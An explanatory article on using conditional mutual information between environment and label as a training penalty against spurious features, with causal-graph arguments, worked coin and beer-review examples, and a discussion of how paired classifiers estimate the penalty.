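# Conditional mutual information between environment and label as a penalty against spurious features

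## What are shortcuts, environments and conditional mutual information?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Researchers train it on labelled examples, adjusting it until its average error is small. Some features reduce this error only because they accompany the label in the training data, though they have nothing to do with what makes it correct. A classifier that relies on these features fails on inputs where they no longer accompany the label. The conditional mutual information penalty is a term that researchers add to the training loss to discourage the use of such features. It requires data from several sources or conditions, with a record of which data point came from which. The penalty is zero when knowing a data point's source or condition doesn't improve the prediction of its label once the classifier's features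 are known.

### Shortcuts

Cows are the usual example. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, submitted photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. The service labeled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". They then measured the problem with camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed spot, so the background hardly changes. After training on images from ten locations, their network misclassified 19% of new animal images from those locations and 41% of images from nine other locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap.

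Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples, so a model can learn to use any feature that lowers this average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that if most cows in the data stand on grass and most camels on sand, a model can classify most examples correctly by whether the landscape is green or beige. The loss does not favour the animal's shape over the background colour, so the model may learn either.

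*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from beer reviews. Reviewers score a beer separately on smell, palate and other aspects, and the task is to find the passage of the review that explains the smell score. The right answer is the sentence about smell, but the sentence about palate also predicts the smell score, because the two senses are related, and so does the overall verdict at the end. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, Chang and colleagues chose the probabilities so that each of the three sentences agrees with the smell score exactly 90% of the time. Predictive power alone then can't distinguish the sentence about smell from the other two.

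*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. The usual test cannot expose them because it splits one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a cow classifier that relies on grass in the background will find it in both. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

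Larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, so that each category tended to have its own JPEG compression setting, a difference people can barely see. When category and setting were strongly linked, the trained networks became less accurate on ordinary test images and more accurate on test images recompressed the same way. There is also no complete list of the shortcuts in a given model, a difficulty that *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes for models that process images and text together.

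### Environments

A shortcut becomes visible when conditions change. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that researchers commonly discard this evidence by shuffling their data before splitting it, so that training and test sets contain similar mixtures. The handwritten digits in the MNIST benchmark, for instance, came from different writers, and shuffling them discarded the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

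The first step in the remedy is to keep that information. An environment, written E, records the conditions, source or group a data point came from, such as a country, hospital, camera location or year. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, and this variation is a reason to suspect that grass is a shortcut.

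The change between environments need not affect the shortcut directly. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues propose the brand as the environment. In their yes-or-no version, they add a second environment that differs from the first only in that 60% of the reviews, instead of 50%, have a favourable sentence about smell. That sentence still agrees with the smell score 90% of the time. But a favourable overall verdict now goes with a good smell score in 92.6% of cases, up from 90%, and an unfavourable verdict goes with a bad one in 86.7%, down from 90%.

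### Causal graphs

The difference between the smell sentence and the overall verdict is a difference in causal position, which researchers describe with a causal graph. The graph consists of variables and arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The gas level and the igniter both have arrows into the flame, and the flame has an arrow into the state of the meat. Four terms recur in arguments about the penalty:

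- A causal parent of a variable is a direct cause of it. The gas level is a parent of the flame.
- A child is a direct effect. The cooked meat is a child of the flame.
- A collider is a variable at which two arrows on a path meet. The flame is a collider on the path gas level → flame ← igniter.
- A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The flame d-separates the gas level from the meat: for someone who knows how high the flame is, the gas level carries no further news about the meat.

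Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value. According to Greenland and Pearl's *Causal Diagrams* (2017), this closes a path that runs through the variable, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A path with a collider is already closed, and conditioning on the collider or one of its effects can open it. In their example, A and B are independent variables, each 0 or 1, and C is their sum. Among the cases with C = 1, A and B are dependent, because one of them must be 1 and the other 0.

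Variables that a set d-separates are statistically independent given that set. The converse can fail, because influences along two paths sometimes cancel.

In a simplified graph of the beer reviews, the brand influences the smell sentence, the smell sentence influences the smell score, and both the brand and the score influence the overall verdict. Conditioning on the smell sentence blocks the path through it from brand to score, while conditioning on the verdict opens another path between them because the verdict is a collider. The penalty relies on this difference and assumes that no arrow leads directly from the environment to the label.

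A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label Y in the training data but is not a causal parent of Y, so its relation to Y can change.

### Measuring what the environment adds

X is the input, and Z is the representation, the features computed or selected from X and passed to the classifier. Information theory can measure how much knowing the environment E reduces uncertainty about the label Y when Z is already known.

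The entropy of the label,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

is the uncertainty about Y before one looks at anything. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known:

$$H(Y\mid Z) = -\sum_{y,z} p(y,z)\log p(y\mid z).$$

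Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. If a classifier gives the true label the probability $q(y\mid z)$, its loss on that example is $-\log q(y\mid z)$, and its risk is the expected loss. The risk is never smaller than $H(Y\mid Z)$, and equals it when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones. The losses of well-trained classifiers can therefore approximate entropies that can't be computed directly.

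Conditional mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about Y on learning E, for someone who already has Z:

$$I(Y;E\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid Z,E).$$

Writing out both entropies and collecting the logarithms gives the same quantity in another form:

$$I(Y;E\mid Z) = \sum_{z,e} p(z,e)\sum_y p(y\mid z,e)\log\frac{p(y\mid z,e)}{p(y\mid z)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the label's distribution within one environment, $p(y\mid z,e)$, with its distribution over all environments, $p(y\mid z)$. The outer sum averages this divergence over the data. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ is zero exactly when Y and E are independent given Z, meaning that for every value of Z that occurs, the label has the same distribution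 in each environment where that value occurs.

An example by Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, is small enough to compute by hand. The label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two equally common environments. The input has two binary features. X₁ is the causal parent of the label and agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ is a child of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. (The pattern follows a well-known benchmark of coloured digits, with X₁ as the digit's shape and X₂ as its colour.)

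When Z = X₂, Z agrees with the label 85% of the time over both environments together, which leaves an uncertainty of $H(Y\mid Z) = 0.4227$ nats. Within the separate environments, the agreement is 80% and 90%, and the uncertainty is 0.5004 and 0.3251 nats, which averages 0.4127. The penalty is the difference, 0.0100 nats. The divergence formula gives the same result, since the 80% and 90% distributions diverge from the 85% one by 0.0090 and 0.0109 nats, which averages 0.0100. When Z = X₁, the penalty is zero because the agreement is 75% in both environments.

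### The training objective

A zero penalty alone is a poor goal. A representation that ignores the input and always has the same value also scores zero in this example, and it is useless. The objective therefore has two parts: the features should leave as little uncertainty about the label as possible, and the environment should add as little as possible to what they reveal. As a formula, training seeks the representation Z of X that attains

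$$\min_{Z}\; H(Y\mid Z) + \lambda\, I(Y;E\mid Z),$$

where the penalty weight λ sets how much predictive power the researcher will give up for stability. At λ = 0 the objective is ERM. As λ grows, it approaches a constrained problem: among all representations with zero penalty, find the one that predicts best.

The table applies the objective to four possible representations in the example of Lin and colleagues, in nats.

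| Representation Z | $H(Y\mid Z)$ | $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ | Objective at λ = 10 | Objective at λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0.6931 | 0 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| X₁ (causal parent) | 0.5623 | 0 | 0.5623 | 0.5623 |
| X₂ (shortcut) | 0.4227 | 0.0100 | 0.5224 | 0.7217 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.3545 | 0.0085 | 0.4399 | 0.6107 |

ERM selects both features because together they leave the least uncertainty about the label, and adding the penalty with λ = 10 does not change this choice. The causal parent X₁ alone scores best only when λ exceeds about 24, because X₂'s rates of agreement with the label in training, 80% and 90%, are so close that the penalty on X₂ is much smaller than its contribution to prediction. Lin and colleagues test on a third environment, where X₂ agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The best classifier using both features follows X₂ whenever the two disagree, so it is right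 85% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. A classifier using X₁ alone is right 75% of the time in both.

That stability costs accuracy in the training environments. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) gives an identity for the information about the label that a representation discards:

$$I(Y;X\mid Z) = I(Y;E\mid Z) + I(Y;X\mid E,Z) - I(Y;E\mid X).$$

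For Z = X₁ in the example, the first term on the right is zero, but the left side is 0.208 nats. The discarded colour was informative even when the environment was known. The same work argues that when environment-linked features of the input help to predict the label, modelling the environment's effect can be better than removing it. The penalty discards useful information if future data resemble the training data, so the case for using it depends on expecting them to differ.

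### Where the idea comes from

The condition behind the penalty comes from invariant causal prediction, a method for discovering causes described in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015). The method starts from the known fact that, in a causal model, the distribution of a target variable given all of its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any other variable. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, overriding its normal causes, as when someone lights the grill with kerosene and a match. To find the causes, the method takes data from several environments and tests every subset of the candidate predictors for this invariance. In the linear version, a subset passes if one regression equation fits every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.

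The set of causal parents passes, provided that no intervention acted on the target itself. Other sets may pass too, so the method takes the cautious option of reporting only the predictors that all passing sets share. If the environments are identical, the empty set also passes, so the passing sets have no predictor in common and the method identifies no causes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, Peters and colleagues found that the activity of one gene varied clearly more under interventions on other genes than in undisturbed cells. Once they conditioned on the activity of a second gene, they could no longer detect a significant difference, so the second gene passed the test as a predictor of the first.

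*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) extended the procedure with general tests of whether the target is independent of the environment given a subset of predictors. If Z is that subset, each is a yes-or-no test of whether $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ is zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues saw two obstacles to using this in machine learning. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the method needs variables that have a place in a causal graph, which single pixels do not. Their invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore learns a representation, instead of selecting one from a list, so that the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Under cross-entropy, the optimal classifier is the conditional distribution of the label given the features, so the ideal form of IRM imposes the same condition as a zero penalty. The practical version enforces this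 condition through the gradient of the loss.

A year later, *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang and colleagues) expressed the condition in terms of entropies, as $H(Y\mid Z,E) = H(Y\mid Z)$, and turned it into a game between three neural networks. One selects a passage Z from the text, another predicts the label from Z alone, and the third predicts it from Z and E. The selector's objective combines the loss of the predictor without E and the gap between the two predictors' losses, so a passage scores well if it predicts the label and adding E does not improve the prediction.

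Also in 2020, Koyama and Yamaguchi, in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, posed the general problem of maximising the information that Z carries about Y, subject to $p(y\mid z,e) = p(y\mid z)$. They measured violations by the average divergence between these two distributions, which is essentially the conditional mutual information, and approximated this divergence by how much the loss gradient varies between environments.

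*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) explicitly includes conditional mutual information in its objective, maximising $I(Z;Y) - \lambda I(Y;E\mid Z)$. This is equivalent to the objective above, because $I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$ and $H(Y)$ does not depend on the representation. Some spurious features, which the paper calls pseudo-invariant, add no penalty in the training environments but still fail in new ones. To counter them, the paper adds a penalty on $I(X;Z)$, an information bottleneck, which makes the representation keep less information about the input.

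## Why should a zero penalty point to the causes of the label?

The link between a zero penalty and the label's causes depends on an assumed causal graph that includes the environment E as a variable. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adds E to the graph as a node, with an arrow to every input variable whose mechanism differs between environments. No arrow points into E, and none runs from E to the label Y. The environment can therefore change the inputs, but not how the label's causes produce the label.

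According to Peters and colleagues, a researcher doesn't need to know which inputs the environment changes, or how, as long as the environment doesn't act on the label itself. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* gives an example of how this condition can fail, using pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays taken at several hospitals. If the hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the same lungs can receive different labels, and in general no representation of the scan makes the label independent of the hospital.

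### The parents screen off the environment

The argument covers every path between E and Y, whichever way its arrows point. By the standard rule, given in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024), a set of variables blocks a path if the set contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects.

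Let Z consist of all the causal parents of Y. A path from E can reach Y in two ways:

- Through a parent. The path's last arrow runs from the parent into Y, so the parent is not a collider on this path. Since Z contains the parent, Z blocks the path. A direct arrow from E to Y would have no variable in the middle to condition on, which is why the graph must not contain one.
- Through a child. Traced from Y, this path starts along an arrow that leaves Y. It ends at E, which has only outgoing arrows, so somewhere along it two arrows must meet. The first meeting point is a collider, and it is an effect of Y. None of Y's effects can also be a parent of Y, because the arrows would then form a loop. Z therefore contains neither the collider nor any of its effects, and the path stays blocked.

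Because every path is blocked, Y and E are independent given Z, and the penalty is zero. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) derives this independence in one step from the rule that, given its parents, a variable in a causal graph is independent of everything except its effects.

Z has to include every parent of Y that E acts on, because omitting one leaves the path E → parent → Y open. The same paper proves that a set with such an omission fails the invariance test, under an assumption explained below. Peters and colleagues add that indirect causes may not adequately replace direct ones. The environment may act on a variable between the indirect cause and the label, and the indirect cause carries no information about that change.

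### A child of the label lets the environment back in

Suppose that Z also includes a child of Y that E affects. The child is a collider on the path E → child ← Y, so conditioning on it opens the path. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the prediction. If X₁ is the parent and X₂ is a child that depends only on Y and E, then

$$p(y\mid x_1,x_2,e)=\frac{p(y\mid x_1)\,p(x_2\mid y,e)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x_1)\,p(x_2\mid y',e)}.$$

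The factor $p(y\mid x_1)$ is the same in every environment, but $p(x_2\mid y,e)$ varies. Suppose again that 80% of the cows in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another, while camels stand on pasture equally rarely in both. A green background is then stronger evidence for "cow" in the second country. A classifier that knows the country can weigh the background accordingly. The penalty is its advantage over a classifier that doesn't know the country. With two possible labels, the prediction depends on the environment if and only if the ratio of $p(x_2\mid y=1,e)$ to $p(x_2\mid y=0,e)$ does.

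An open path allows dependence but does not guarantee it, because influences can cancel. Concluding that the penalty is positive therefore also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Gu and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since violations have probability zero under suitable ways of drawing a model at random. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a family of models with Gaussian features, where exact cancellation occurs only at degenerate parameter values. Neither result rules out near-cancellation, which leaves the penalty positive but very small.

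### Why the features must also predict well

The argument shows that the parents have a zero penalty, but other representations, such as a constant, can have one too. Conditioning on a constant changes nothing:

$$I(Y;E\mid Z)=I(Y;E)\quad\text{when } Z \text{ is constant.}$$

The penalty on a constant is zero only if each label is equally common in every environment, as in the example of Lin and colleagues. Li and colleagues justify the predictive term in their objective by remarking that even a constant would satisfy the invariance condition. This contradicts their own graph, from which they derive that the label depends on the environment. Label frequencies can therefore differ between environments, and a constant then has a positive penalty.

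The objective still needs the predictive term, because a constant sometimes has zero penalty, and an incomplete set of the label's parents may too if the environment doesn't affect the missing ones. Gu and colleagues include the pooled loss for this reason, to stop their method from collapsing to an overly cautious solution.

Maximising prediction is less conservative than invariant causal prediction, which reports only the variables that all passing sets share. The penalised objective tends to include every parent of the label that improves prediction. It also includes any non-cause that improves prediction and passes, such as a child of the label that the environment does not affect.

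### A strong shortcut can carry a tiny penalty

In Lin and colleagues' two-environment example, X₁ is a fair coin that matches the label 75% of the time, and X₂ matches it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment. The main alternative to the parent X₁ is the pair (X₁, X₂), which contains both the cause and the shortcut.

The two features either agree or disagree:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
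|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data where X₁ and X₂ agree | 65% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Label equals their common value | 92.3% | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| Share of data where X₁ and X₂ disagree | 35% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Label equals X₂ | 57.1% | 75.0% | 65.4% |

The pooled column gives an uncertainty of $H(Y\mid X_1,X_2)=0.3545$ nats. The separate environments give 0.4153 and 0.2766, which average 0.3459. The penalty on the pair is the difference, 0.0085 nats, and about two-thirds of it comes from cases where the features disagree. In those cases the shortcut is little better than chance in environment 1 but right three times out of four in environment 2.

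X₁ alone, with an uncertainty of 0.5623 nats and no penalty, beats the pair when

$$0.5623 < 0.3545+0.0085\,\lambda,$$

which, with unrounded figures, means λ above 24.3. Against X₂ alone, a weight above 14.0 would be enough. In bits, which come from base-2 logarithms, the uncertainties for X₁, X₂ and the pair are 0.811, 0.610 and 0.511, and the penalties are 0, 0.0144 and 0.0123. The choice of unit does not affect the thresholds.

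The penalty is so small because it measures something different from the strength of the shortcut. If X₂ agrees with the label at rates $a-\delta$ and $a+\delta$ in the two environments, the penalty on X₂ alone is approximately

$$I(Y;E\mid X_2)\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2a(1-a)}.$$

For $a=0.85$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 0.0098 nats, close to the exact value of 0.0100. X₂'s predictive value in the pooled data depends only on the average rate $a$, but the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the penalty to about a quarter without making X₂ any less predictive.

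The next table keeps the average at 85% and varies only the gap. The pooled data are the same in every row.

| Agreement of X₂ with the label in the two environments | Penalty on the pair (nats) | λ needed for X₁ alone to win |
|---|---|---|
| 84% and 86% | 0.0003 | about 620 |
| 80% and 90% | 0.0085 | 24.3 |
| 75% and 95% | 0.0366 | 5.7 |
| 70% and 100% | 0.1044 | 2.0 |

A small measured penalty is therefore poor evidence that a representation is free of shortcuts, since the penalty can also be small when the training environments resemble each other. The pooled data cannot show which feature is the shortcut either, because a process in which X₂ is the cause and X₁ the shortcut would produce the same pooled data.

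Gu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for regression with squared error and a related penalty. For each set of variables, they compare the bias that spurious variables introduce into the pooled prediction with the variation between the environments' separate predictions. Their guarantee requires a penalty weight at least eight times the largest ratio of bias to variation. For the coin example, their formula gives a ratio of about 31, so the guarantee would start at a weight of about 250. The factor of eight is a safety margin in the proof, so smaller weights may also work. They also show that with enough data a larger weight does not slow the estimator's convergence, so they recommend a high one.

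### Three sentences of a beer review

In the coin example, the shortcut itself changes between environments, but in Chang and colleagues' beer review example, only the cause needs to change. Y is the smell score, X₁ is the sentence about smell, X₂ is the overall verdict, and X₃ is the sentence about palate. X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂. X₃ has no direct connection with Y. It copies X₁ and X₂ when they agree and is decided by a coin flip when they don't.

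The second environment raises the share of favourable smell sentences from 50% to 60% and changes nothing else. This raises the share of good smell scores from 50% to 58% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The verdict still matches the score 90% of the time, whether the score is good or bad. But because good scores are now more common, a favourable verdict is stronger evidence of a good score, and an unfavourable verdict is weaker evidence of a bad one. The same is true of the palate sentence. The score is good in 91.2% of cases when that sentence is favourable, and bad in 88.3% when it is unfavourable.

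If the two environments are equally common, the uncertainties and penalties in nats are:

| Representation Z | $H(Y\mid Z)$ | $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0.6899 | 0.0032 |
| X₁ (smell) | 0.3251 | 0 |
| X₂ (overall verdict) | 0.3239 | 0.0012 |
| X₃ (palate) | 0.3248 | 0.0003 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.1788 | 0 |

Here the constant has a penalty because the label rates differ between environments. Among the single sentences, ordinary training would choose the verdict, which predicts slightly better than the cause in the pooled data. A penalty weight of about 1 is enough to make training choose the cause instead. The penalties are much smaller than in the coin example, but so is the predictive advantage they have to outweigh.

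In the last row, the smell sentence and the verdict together have no penalty and predict far better than the smell sentence alone, so no value of λ removes the verdict from the pair. The environment acts only on X₁, so once X₁ is in the representation, the verdict adds no information about the environment. The small shift gives the verdict and the palate sentence a penalty only when the selector uses them without the smell sentence. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues limit the length of the selected passage, which can force such a choice. They also point out that environments may change how X₂ and X₃ arise, and such a change would in general give the pair a penalty too.

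### Protection against the worst case

Finding the causes is useful for prediction if the causes remain reliable when other features fail. Chang and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for the graph of the beer example. A classifier learns $p(y\mid z)$ from the training environments, and an adversary then designs the test environment. The adversary can choose the distribution $\pi_1$ of X₁, the distribution $\pi_2$ of X₂ given X₁ and Y, and the distribution $\pi_3$ of X₃ given X₁ and X₂. It cannot change how X₁ produces Y. If $L_{\text{test}}$ is the cross-entropy loss in the test environment, then $Z=X_1$ solves

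$$\min_{Z\subseteq\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}}\;\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3}\;L_{\text{test}}(Z;\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3).$$

Besides the graph, the theorem assumes that there is enough training data, that the classifier does not take the environment as an input and can represent the true probabilities, and that training reaches the global optimum.

In the proof, the adversary makes X₂ and X₃ pure noise. Only X₁ then carries information about the label, so no classifier can have a loss below $H(Y\mid X_1)$ in the test environment. A classifier that uses X₁ alone attains this loss whatever the adversary does to X₂ and X₃, because $p(y\mid x_1)$ is the same as in training. Every other subset therefore has a worst-case loss at least as high.

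The pair in the last row of the table, the smell sentence and the verdict, has a zero penalty in training. A classifier trained on the pair has a training loss of 0.179 nats, but if the verdict becomes a coin flip in the test environment, its loss rises to 0.572. The loss of a classifier that uses only the smell sentence stays at 0.325. The theorem establishes that the cause is the safest choice, but whether penalised training finds the cause depends on the training environments.

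Other work extends the guarantee beyond this one graph. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla and Schölkopf, 2015) had already proved that predicting from an invariant subset of the variables is optimal in an adversarial setting. It also gives examples in which the tasks are so diverse that using this subset beats pooling the data even on average. Koyama and Yamaguchi replace the graph with a more general condition on the possible environments. Each environment must have a modified version in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. In their example, a photographer who has a picture of a dog on grass could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the dog in front of a green screen, so that the dog looks the same but the background is uninformative.

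This condition is also open to objection. Koyama and Yamaguchi concede that if every animal the classifier will be used on is in its natural habitat, the background always helps and ignoring it is not optimal. Even when the environments vary widely, using every stable feature may not be the safest choice. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that a subset of the stable features can sometimes do better in the worst case, and gives a condition on the causal graph under which the whole set is optimal.

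## How do two classifiers measure the penalty?

The coin and beer examples give exact probabilities, so their penalties can be computed by hand. For photographs or whole reviews, $p(y\mid z)$ is unknown, and it can't be estimated by counting the labels for each value of Z because a representation with hundreds of dimensions rarely takes the same value twice. Researchers therefore train classifiers and use their losses in place of the entropies.

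### The risk gap

Suppose the pooled classifier gives label y the probability $q(y\mid z)$. Adding and subtracting $\log p(Y\mid Z)$ inside the expected loss splits its risk into two parts:

$$L_{\text{pooled}}=\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid Z)]=H(Y\mid Z)+\varepsilon_{\text{pooled}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expected value. The second part, the excess risk, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the classifier's probabilities from the true ones. Because this divergence is never negative, the risk can't fall below the entropy. *FedCova* (2026), a paper on learning from data with wrong labels, also relies on this inequality.

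The same split applies to the environment-aware classifier, which gives label y the probability $r(y\mid z,e)$:

$$L_{\text{aware}}=\mathbb{E}[-\log r(Y\mid Z,E)]=H(Y\mid Z,E)+\varepsilon_{\text{aware}}.$$

If both classifiers reach their lowest possible risk, the excess terms vanish and the difference is the penalty:

$$\min_q L_{\text{pooled}}-\min_r L_{\text{aware}}=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid Z,E)=I(Y;E\mid Z).$$

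This difference is the risk gap. For the shortcut X₂ in the coin example, it is the familiar penalty of 0.0100 nats.

The subtraction also works for other kinds of information. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) estimates $I(X;Z)$ by fitting one model to Z alone and another to Z given X, then subtracting their losses. The information it measures is several orders of magnitude larger than the logarithm of the number of classes. By contrast, the penalty on a shortcut can be much smaller than the two risks used to compute it. In the coin example, the gap is about 2% of either risk, so a 1% error in one risk shifts the estimate by about 40%.

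### Training three networks against each other

The penalty has to shape the representation while the classifiers that measure it are still learning. A third network, the encoder g, computes Z from X. All three networks share one objective:

$$\min_{g,\,q}\;\max_{r}\;\; L_{\text{pooled}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{pooled}}-L_{\text{aware}}).$$

The environment-aware classifier r affects only $L_{\text{aware}}$, which has a minus sign in the objective, so maximising over r trains this classifier to predict as well as possible. If r minimised the objective along with the other two networks, it could do so by predicting badly, and the gap between the losses would measure nothing. The pooled classifier affects only $L_{\text{pooled}}$, so it is also trained to minimise its own loss. The encoder has to lower $L_{\text{pooled}}$ and raise $L_{\text{aware}}$, which Chang and colleagues describe as a cooperative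 game with the pooled classifier and an adversarial game with the environment-aware one.

They propose alternating gradient steps. One round can run as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples from all environments, each with its input x, label y and environment e. Compute z = g(x) for each.
2. Update the environment-aware classifier with the gradient that lowers $L_{\text{aware}}$, leaving the encoder unchanged. Repeat this step if the classifier lags behind the encoder.
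3. Update the pooled classifier with the gradient that lowers $L_{\text{pooled}}$, again leaving the encoder unchanged.
4. Recompute both losses. Update the encoder with the gradient that lowers $(1+\lambda)L_{\text{pooled}}-\lambda L_{\text{aware}}$, leaving both classifiers unchanged.

In step 4, the encoder's gradient passes through both classifiers. If the two make identical predictions, their gradients cancel except for one copy of the pooled gradient, and the encoder trains as it would under ERM. The penalty acts only where knowing the environment changes the prediction. The encoder's update also doesn't need to account for how the classifiers would respond to it, because at a classifier's minimum, small changes in its parameters leave its loss unchanged to first order.

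After training, the researcher discards the environment-aware classifier. The encoder and the pooled classifier make the predictions, so new data need no environment labels.

Chang and colleagues face an extra difficulty because their encoder selects words. Each word is either kept or dropped, and that choice has no useful gradient. They use the kept-or-dropped choice to compute the prediction, but they update the encoder with the gradient of a smooth substitute.

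### How the environment enters the classifier

Chang and colleagues use a single environment-aware network with E as an additional input. It has the same type and size as the pooled network, a recurrent network with 256 hidden units in each direction. They also apply a function h to the gap, so the selector minimises

$$L_{\text{pooled}}+\lambda\,h(L_{\text{pooled}}-L_{\text{aware}}).$$

The function $h$ must be convex and strictly increasing for positive gaps. Two examples are $h(t)=t$, which gives the objective above, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $h(t)=\max(0,t)$. The true gap cannot be negative, but the measured gap can be if the environment-aware classifier has not trained enough. With $h(t)=t$, the encoder can then lower the objective by making the gap more negative, though this is unrelated to invariance. The ReLU sets the penalty to zero when the measured gap is negative.

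If the joint objective were implemented as written, the ReLU would also turn off the environment-aware classifier's gradient just when that classifier needs more training. Training the classifier on its own loss, as in step 2, avoids this.

Li and colleagues, in their invariant information bottleneck, also give the second classifier the features and the environment's index. They tested classifiers with a single linear layer and with three layers. The choice matters for the estimate. If a linear classifier receives E as extra inputs beside Z, it computes log-odds of the form

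$$w\cdot z+b_e.$$

A linear classifier with E as an input can shift its predictions up or down in each environment, but it must give every other feature the same weight everywhere. In the coin example, the label is equally common in both environments, and only the reliability of X₂ changes. A shift doesn't help, so the best linear classifier with E does no better than the one without it. The measured gap for the shortcut is therefore exactly zero, although the true penalty is 0.0100 nats. To detect this kind of change, a classifier needs products of features and environment indicators, or hidden layers that can approximate them. On rotated digits, Li and colleagues' three-layer classifiers were about two percentage points more accurate in each of the four settings they compared, though they don't attribute this difference to the estimate.

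Lin and colleagues give each environment its own classifier, or head, on top of the shared representation. Let $L_e(w)$ be the risk within environment e of a classifier with parameters w. If w belongs to the pooled classifier and $w_e$ to the head for environment e, the gap is

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\bigl[L_e(w)-L_e(w_e)\bigr].$$

Even linear heads find the penalty of 0.0100 here, because each one can weight X₂ differently. The formula also gives each environment's contribution. Each head can copy the pooled classifier, so with fully trained heads the gap on the training data is never negative. But the number of heads grows with the number of environments, and each head learns from only one environment's data. A single network with E as input can share what it learns between environments, so it is more practical when there are many small environments.

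### The direction of the error

Real classifiers fall short of their lowest risk. Subtracting the two split risks gives the measured gap exactly:

$$L_{\text{pooled}}-L_{\text{aware}}=I(Y;E\mid Z)+\varepsilon_{\text{pooled}}-\varepsilon_{\text{aware}}.$$

Each risk is an upper bound on its entropy, but the difference between the two risks can be larger or smaller than the true penalty. Underfitting the pooled classifier raises the estimate, and underfitting the environment-aware classifier lowers it. The table shows this for the shortcut X₂, whose true penalty is 0.0100 nats. The percentages are the probabilities that each classifier assigns to the label matching X₂.

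| Pooled classifier | Environment-aware classifier (environments 1 and 2) | Measured gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% and 90% | 0.0100 |
| 80% | 80% and 90% | 0.0183 |
| 85% | 85% and 85% | 0 |
| 85% | 80% and 80% | −0.0084 |
| 80% | 80% and 80% | 0 |

Both classifiers in the first row are optimal. In the second row, the pooled classifier is slightly underconfident, and the estimate almost doubles. In the third, the environment-aware classifier has not learned to use the environment, so the shortcut appears invariant. The last row shows that giving both classifiers the same architecture is not enough. Both have excess risk, but the environment-aware classifier has more, and the penalty disappears.

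Overestimating the penalty can make the encoder discard useful features, while underestimating it lets the encoder keep shortcuts. When the classifiers underfit, an underestimate is probably the greater danger, because the environment-aware classifier has more to learn and must readjust whenever the encoder changes. The encoder's gradient also pushes $L_{\text{aware}}$ up, so training favours representations that are hard for this classifier to use, whether or not they are invariant. One check is to freeze the encoder after training and fit two new classifiers to its output. Overfitting and sampling noise distort the gap between the two losses in other ways.

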